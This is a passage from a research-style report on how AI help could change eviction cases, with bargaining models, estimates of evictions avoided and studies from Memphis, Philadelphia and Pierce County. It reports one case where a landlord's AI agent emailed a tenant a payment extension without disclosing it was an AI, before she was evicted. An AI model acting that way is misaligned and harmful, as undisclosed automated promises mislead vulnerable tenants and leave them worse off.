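Courts could collect better evidence at fairly low cost. For example, a court could ask a random sample of tenants, including those who never filed an answer, about their use of AI, and then follow their cases. The court could compare success rates for tenants who used AI and those who did not, although this would not show that AI caused any difference. The survey would also show how many tenants use AI, which tasks they use it for, and whether most of them find it before the deadline to answer or only after they have lost.

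## How much AI help could change, and how landlords and courts could respond

Until courts collect such data, any estimate of what AI help could change has to rely on studies of other kinds of help. If an AI tool were as effective as the Pierce County postcard at getting tenants to court, it might prevent about 19 formal evictions per 1,000 cases. That would be good value for a cheap tool, but the offer of a free lawyer in Memphis prevented about 139 eviction judgments per 1,000. Landlords and courts may also change their behaviour once more tenants respond.

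### What each side gets without a deal

Most tenants who come to court settle, so Caspi and Rafkin interpret their Memphis results with a model of bargaining in which each side compares a deal with what it would get from a judgment. Suppose a judgment would cost the tenant $3,000 in moving costs, debt and a damaged record, and would be worth $1,000 to the landlord after court costs and an empty month. If the tenant pays anything between $1,000 and $3,000 and the landlord drops the case, both are better off. With equal bargaining power they settle at $2,000, while a tenant with more power might pay $1,400.

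Help can change what a judgment is worth to each side, which affects both whether a deal is possible and its price, or it can give the tenant more bargaining power, which affects only the price. Because lawyers in Memphis reduced judgments, Caspi and Rafkin infer that the lawyers changed what the two sides could expect without a deal. The study offers less evidence that bargaining power changed. In the follow-up survey, tenants with lawyers were about as likely as others to try to bargain. The share of the landlord's demand that they paid was 10 percentage points lower, from an average of 18 percent, but chance could explain that difference.

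An AI tool could affect the bargain by helping the tenant file an answer that delays the case. If the delay costs the landlord $600 in rent and is worth $600 to the tenant, the possible deals now run from $400 to $2,400. The tenant gets better terms, but a deal becomes more likely only if the delay costs the landlord more than the tenant gains, for example because the landlord has to pay a lawyer for another hearing. A valid defence, such as a leaking ceiling, also improves the tenant's terms at the landlord's expense, and may occasionally end the case.

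Rent aid can make a deal possible by adding outside money. A landlord with a better-paying renter waiting might value a judgment at $3,500, more than the tenant would pay to avoid it. If a fund pays the landlord $4,000 to drop the case, a deal becomes possible. Caspi and Rafkin describe rent aid as improving what the tenant gets without a deal, but in their model that would make a deal less likely. Treating the aid as money paid when the two sides reach a deal fits the Memphis results better.

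A credible threat of trial would be the hardest thing for AI to provide. A trial is expensive for both sides, so the prospect of one encourages settlement, but only if the landlord believes the tenant will go through with it. A jury demand from a lawyer who regularly tries cases is believable, but one that a chatbot drafted in seconds gives the landlord little reason to expect the tenant to show up and argue the case.

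The model assumes that both sides know what a court would do, and that the tenant can afford any settlement they would prefer to eviction. A chatbot might help tenants understand what a court would do, for instance by correcting one who thinks the case is already over. The second assumption is often false. More than half of the tenants in the Memphis survey offered their landlord money or agreed to pay later, but fewer than half of those who made an offer paid anything with their own money.

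### Legal help does not pay the arrears

Brodie and Bowman (2023), in *Lawyers Aren't Rent*, argue that most low-income tenants facing eviction need rent money rather than a lawyer. Both have worked on the tenants' side, either representing tenants or managing lawyers who did. They write that about three-quarters of eviction cases are over unpaid rent, and that most tenants in those cases have no defence.

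Their example is an invented California family who owe three months' rent, $7,350, and whose only plausible defence is weak heating. If the family wins and the court reduces the debt by 20 percent, they have five days to pay $5,880 or the landlord gets the judgment. Rent aid takes weeks or months to arrive. Even if a chatbot found the defence, completed the answer and prepared the family perfectly for trial, they would still have only five days to find the money.

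In the example, a private rent fund saves the family's home, and the lawyer secures an agreement that gives the fund time to pay. Such funds usually pay at most $5,000 to $7,000, once a year, and only to tenants who can show they will be able to afford the rent afterwards. Brodie and Bowman suggest that advocates without law degrees could handle these cases, leaving lawyers free for disputes about facts or new questions of law. An AI tool could do part of the advocate's job by finding a fund, checking whether the tenant meets its criteria and listing the required documents. It could also warn a tenant against signing an agreement that requires payment before the fund is likely to pay.

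But Brodie and Bowman acknowledge that some landlords who already want a tenant out wait for a missed payment, because nonpayment is easier to prove than a nuisance. Such a landlord may refuse the money, and the tenant then still needs a defence. Rent aid without legal help may also not be enough, since it had small effects on evictions in earlier studies.

### A calculation for 1,000 tenants

The postcard in Pierce County, Washington, raised court attendance by 8.3 percentage points. If it had the same effect elsewhere, sending it to 1,000 tenants would bring 83 more to court. In Philadelphia, appearing in court made tenants who arrived late 23 percentage points less likely to face a formal eviction. If appearing helped these 83 tenants as much, about 19 of them would avoid a formal eviction.

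| Kind of help | Evictions avoided | Per 1,000 tenants who |
|---|---|---|
| Self-help mailing, Arizona | No overall effect | were sent the mailing |
| AI tool that works like the postcard | 19 (calculated) | are contacted |
| Offer of a lawyer, Memphis, without rent aid | 55, could be zero | got the offer |
| Offer of a lawyer, Memphis, whole trial | 139 | got the offer |
| Having a lawyer, Memphis, without rent aid | 80, could be zero | took a lawyer because of the offer |
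| Having a lawyer, Memphis, whole trial | 225 | took a lawyer because of the offer |

The figure of 19 covers everyone the tool contacts, so it should be compared with the effect of offering tenants a lawyer. Among people who act on the help, the effects look similar, with 230 evictions avoided per 1,000 extra tenants who appear in court and 225 per 1,000 tenants who have a lawyer. The totals differ mainly because 61 percent of tenants offered a lawyer in Memphis got one, while the postcard brought only 8 percent more tenants to court.

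The calculation depends on seven assumptions:

- **The tool raises attendance as much as the postcard did.** A tool without the postcard's offer of a free lawyer and familiar logo would probably bring in fewer people.
- **It reaches everyone.** Von Geldern's team mailed the postcard to every tenant in the treatment group, but a chatbot helps only people who open it. If one tenant in five used the tool, and attendance rose by 8.3 points only among them, the total would fall from 19 to about 4.
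- **The extra tenants gain as much as Philadelphia's late arrivals**, who had already made the trip to court.
- **The court helps the two sides settle, as Philadelphia's does.**
- **The studies measure the same thing.** Philadelphia's figure covers any legal obligation to move out, and Memphis's covers judgments within 180 days. Neither counts homes kept.
- **The tool changes only attendance.**
- **Landlords and courts don't react.**

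The uncertainty in the postcard's effect alone, from 1 to 16 points, gives a range of about 2 to 37 evictions avoided.

The assumption about attendance may matter most. In Pierce County, 52 percent of tenants, or 520 of every 1,000, came to the hearing without a postcard. If better preparation reduced formal evictions among them by 5 percentage points, it would prevent another 26, more than the extra attendance did. But if bad advice raised their formal eviction rate by 4 points, it would cancel the whole benefit of the extra attendance. The quality of advice to people who would have come anyway could therefore matter more than the number of new people the tool brings in.

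Even a small effect from an AI tool could be worth paying for. The Memphis lawyers cost about $290 a case, so providing them to 610 of 1,000 tenants would cost roughly $1,300 per judgment avoided at the rate for the whole trial, not counting the rent aid. At $10 per tenant contacted, an AI tool would cost about $500 per formal eviction avoided.

### Advantages of being in court often

A tenant who does appear in court usually faces a lawyer who is there regularly. In *Why the Haves Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter contrasted "repeat players", who use the courts often, with "one-shotters", who use them only occasionally. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (1999) explains that repeat players can improve a strategy from one case to the next and build informal relations with judges and clerks.

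Landlords' lawyers in Philadelphia are overwhelmingly repeat players. *Legal Infrastructure Organizes Eviction* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) analysed 755,004 of the city's landlord-tenant records, filed between 1969 and 2022. In a typical year, the ten busiest landlord lawyers handled 82 percent of the cases in which the landlord had a lawyer. The ten busiest landlords filed only about 15 percent of cases. When both sides had lawyers, those lawyers had faced each other within the previous year in 58 percent of cases.

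It is less clear that this familiarity harms tenants. Cases between lawyers who had met more often ended in fewer defaults and more agreements, but also in slightly more writs. When Papamichalis and Ruane accounted for the judge and for each lawyer separately, most of the effect disappeared. *A Classic at 25* (1999) had already criticized Galanter's theory on the grounds that nobody had shown repeat playing to be important in litigation. The Philadelphia result fits that objection, but it covers only tenants with lawyers, and unrepresented tenants have no such relationship with the landlord's lawyer.

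The evidence on written agreements is more encouraging for AI help. Papamichalis and Ruane sorted 220,622 agreements by the standard form they followed, and the form accounted for 93 percent of the variation in how strict the terms were. Part of that figure is automatic, because agreements with the same wording get the same score. But after controlling for the form, they found that which lawyer the landlord used made almost no difference. An AI tool given the common forms could show a tenant which clause allows a lockout after a missed payment, and whether a term is standard or unusually harsh.

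| Repeat player's advantage | Could AI supply it? |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of rules, forms and deadlines | Mostly, if its answers are right |
| Ready-made documents | Yes |
| Knowledge of what a particular judge or landlord usually accepts | Only with data on past cases |
| Familiarity with judges and clerks | No |
| A believable threat to go to trial | Rarely |
| Freedom to lose one case and try again in the next | No |

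The people who run a tool with many users could learn from far more cases than any single tenant has. The Tenant Power Toolkit's team, for example, could learn which defences work against which landlords if enough tenants reported how their cases ended.

### Cheaper help for tenants, cheaper cases for landlords

AI could narrow the gap between landlords and tenants because free drafting and advice should help tenants more, since most landlords already have a lawyer and most tenants don't. The trial with Los Angeles caseworkers supports this, as correct suggestions helped most on the questions caseworkers knew least about. The growth in federal lawsuits by people without lawyers also suggests that cheaper drafting brings more people into court, but this may not apply to tenants, who have to respond within days to a case someone else started.

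Landlords might gain as much by filing more cases at lower cost. Their filings are already repetitive, which makes them easy to automate. In Philadelphia, about half of residential cases came from an address with another filing in the previous year, and in four-fifths of those the same landlord had filed before. Papamichalis and Ruane also found that landlords filed between 0.13 and 0.21 more cases a month after they first hired a high-volume lawyer. Cheaper case handling might have a similar effect, but this is weak evidence because these landlords' filings were already on a different trend before they hired one.

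Drafting is only a small part of what an eviction costs a landlord, who also pays filing fees and loses rent while the home is empty. AI would save little drafting time for a law firm that reuses the same forms every week. Small landlords without lawyers may have more to gain from it than large ones. Eviction filings have not surged so far. In the cities that the research group Eviction Lab tracks, they fell slightly from 1.3 million in 2024 to 1.28 million in 2025, according to Bisnow's *'Illegitimate' Or 'Leveling The Playing Field'?* (2026).

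*Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters* (Bisaha, 2026) reports that landlords also use chatbots to deal with tenants directly. This can help or harm either side. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman* (Landymore, 2026) describes the North Carolina eviction mentioned earlier. Laura Mack owed $4,000, and an AI agent called Olivia emailed her that she could pay on November 30. The emails did not disclose that they came from an AI. Days later Mack received an eviction notice, and the leasing office told her that the agent had granted the extension by mistake. She has asked a court to reverse the eviction and is living in a hotel.

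Olivia's emails also mentioned the hole in Mack's bathroom ceiling. A tenant could use a message like that to prove that the landlord knew about a defect. The Arizona tenant with the broken air conditioning lacked such proof. By putting conversations in writing, automation may leave tenants with better evidence than a phone call to the office would.

Cheaper tenant screening could do more lasting damage. Papamichalis and Ruane cite research showing that landlords and screening companies reuse court filings in ways that are often hard to see. If AI makes it cheap to check every applicant's court history, a filing could hurt even a tenant who wins, and better help in court would come too late to prevent that. This is a prediction, and laws that seal records or keep cases out of screening reports would limit the harm. Landlords could also raise rents to recover the cost of slower cases. A model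 of San Diego quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy predicts that a right to counsel would raise homelessness by 15 percent for this reason.

### Faster hearings and stricter filing rules

Many eviction courts can keep to their schedules only because most tenants default or settle. Brodie and Bowman cite a finding that more than 70 percent of eviction hearings in Memphis in 2021 took less than a minute. At one minute each, 1,000 cases take about 17 hours. If 83 more tenants appeared and each needed 15 minutes, that would add about 21 hours. Without more judges, a court would have to postpone cases, press harder for settlements or shorten hearings. The last two responses could undo much of what tenants gained by appearing.

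Courts have limited room to speed up eviction cases, because every state already gives them priority over other civil cases and trials often follow within days or weeks. Courts are more likely to tighten filing rules, since appeals courts have begun to penalize people without lawyers for fabricated citations. Tenants who answer on a court form are less threatened by those penalties than by new fees and formalities, like the ones that stopped JustFix's repair form in New York.

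But courts and lawmakers have also made changes that help tenants, such as California's longer deadline to answer and Tacoma's rule against defaults. If more tenants respond, a court could invest in mediators or clearer forms.

Adding to landlords' paperwork seems less promising. Martin and von Geldern conclude from Washington cases that slightly heavier requirements for landlords don't meaningfully improve tenants' access to justice. A landlord with a lawyer or AI can easily meet such requirements. Martin and von Geldern instead recommend clearer messages from the court, simpler logistics and more flexible ways to take part. These changes would also make AI help more useful, because a chatbot can explain a clear procedure more reliably than a confusing one.

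### The dispute over habitability claims

Landlords already complain that more tenants are raising defences. Bisnow reported in October 2026 that more tenants facing eviction were raising habitability claims and that the resulting settlements could cost landlords tens of thousands of dollars each. Mike Newhouse, a Los Angeles lawyer, called many of the claims "illegitimate" and said AI helps tenants produce the paperwork almost instantly. Matt Hill, who represents tenants in Baltimore, said tenants were learning about rules that already existed and wanted landlords to follow them.

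This is weak evidence that AI caused the increase. Bisnow mainly credits wider access to lawyers, through right-to-counsel laws in about 21 cities, two counties and five states. The claim about AI comes from one lawyer and isn't backed by any counts. Court data could separate the two explanations. If access to lawyers is responsible, habitability claims should rise mainly where tenants gained a right to counsel. If AI is responsible, they should also rise among tenants without lawyers elsewhere.

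An increase in claims also doesn't show that they are false. Brodie and Bowman cite a study by Nicole Summers, which found that tenants with valid habitability claims usually got no rent reduction, even when they had a lawyer. If landlords rarely paid for real defects in the past, better information should lead to some increase in claims. Courts could compare the claims with housing inspection records. If inspectors confirm the same share of claims as before, tenants are reporting more real defects, but if the share falls, Newhouse's complaint has some basis.

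In the bargaining model, a landlord may pay to settle even a weak claim if a trial would cost more, so a settlement doesn't show who was right. But if AI produces large numbers of similar claims, landlords may stop paying until they see photographs, repair requests or an inspection report. Tenants whose homes have real defects but who have no evidence would then do worse than they do now. A chatbot may therefore help more by getting a tenant to photograph a leak and report it in writing than by adding more argument to the claim.

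The value of the defence also varies by state. John Pollock of the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel told Bisnow that a landlord's refusal to make repairs is admissible as an eviction defence in 15 states. Brodie and Bowman write that the duty to pay rent depends on habitable conditions in almost every jurisdiction. Both may be right, because a state can make rent depend on habitability and still restrict the use of that rule in eviction cases. A chatbot that gives only the general rule could encourage a tenant to withhold rent in a state where doing so leads directly to a judgment against them.

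### Tenants an AI tool may miss

People close to eviction often lose their phone or internet service when they stop paying bills, as Caspi and Rafkin found when they tried to survey tenants in Memphis. A postcard can still reach a tenant who has no working phone for a chatbot, link or text message. Even a tenant with a phone may not have enough data to upload photographs or attend a remote hearing.

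A tenant who speaks little English may understand a chatbot's translated advice but not the document the landlord's lawyer hands over, because court forms, hearings and hallway agreements are usually in English. In New York, lawyers made a larger difference in neighbourhoods with more noncitizens. The tenants who gain most from having a lawyer with them may therefore include many whom a text-based tool helps least.

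Illness or disability was among the most common reasons for default in the Massachusetts survey. A chatbot that reads a summons aloud could help a blind tenant, and one that drafts a request for a remote hearing could help someone who can't travel. A tenant in hospital or in a mental health crisis may not be able to start using a chatbot, and would need a relative, a caseworker or the court to act first.

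If a quarter of tenants couldn't use the tool and everyone else gained as before, the estimate of 19 evictions avoided would fall to about 14. The excluded tenants could also end up worse off than they are today if courts shorten hearings or landlords demand more proof because of other people's AI-written claims.
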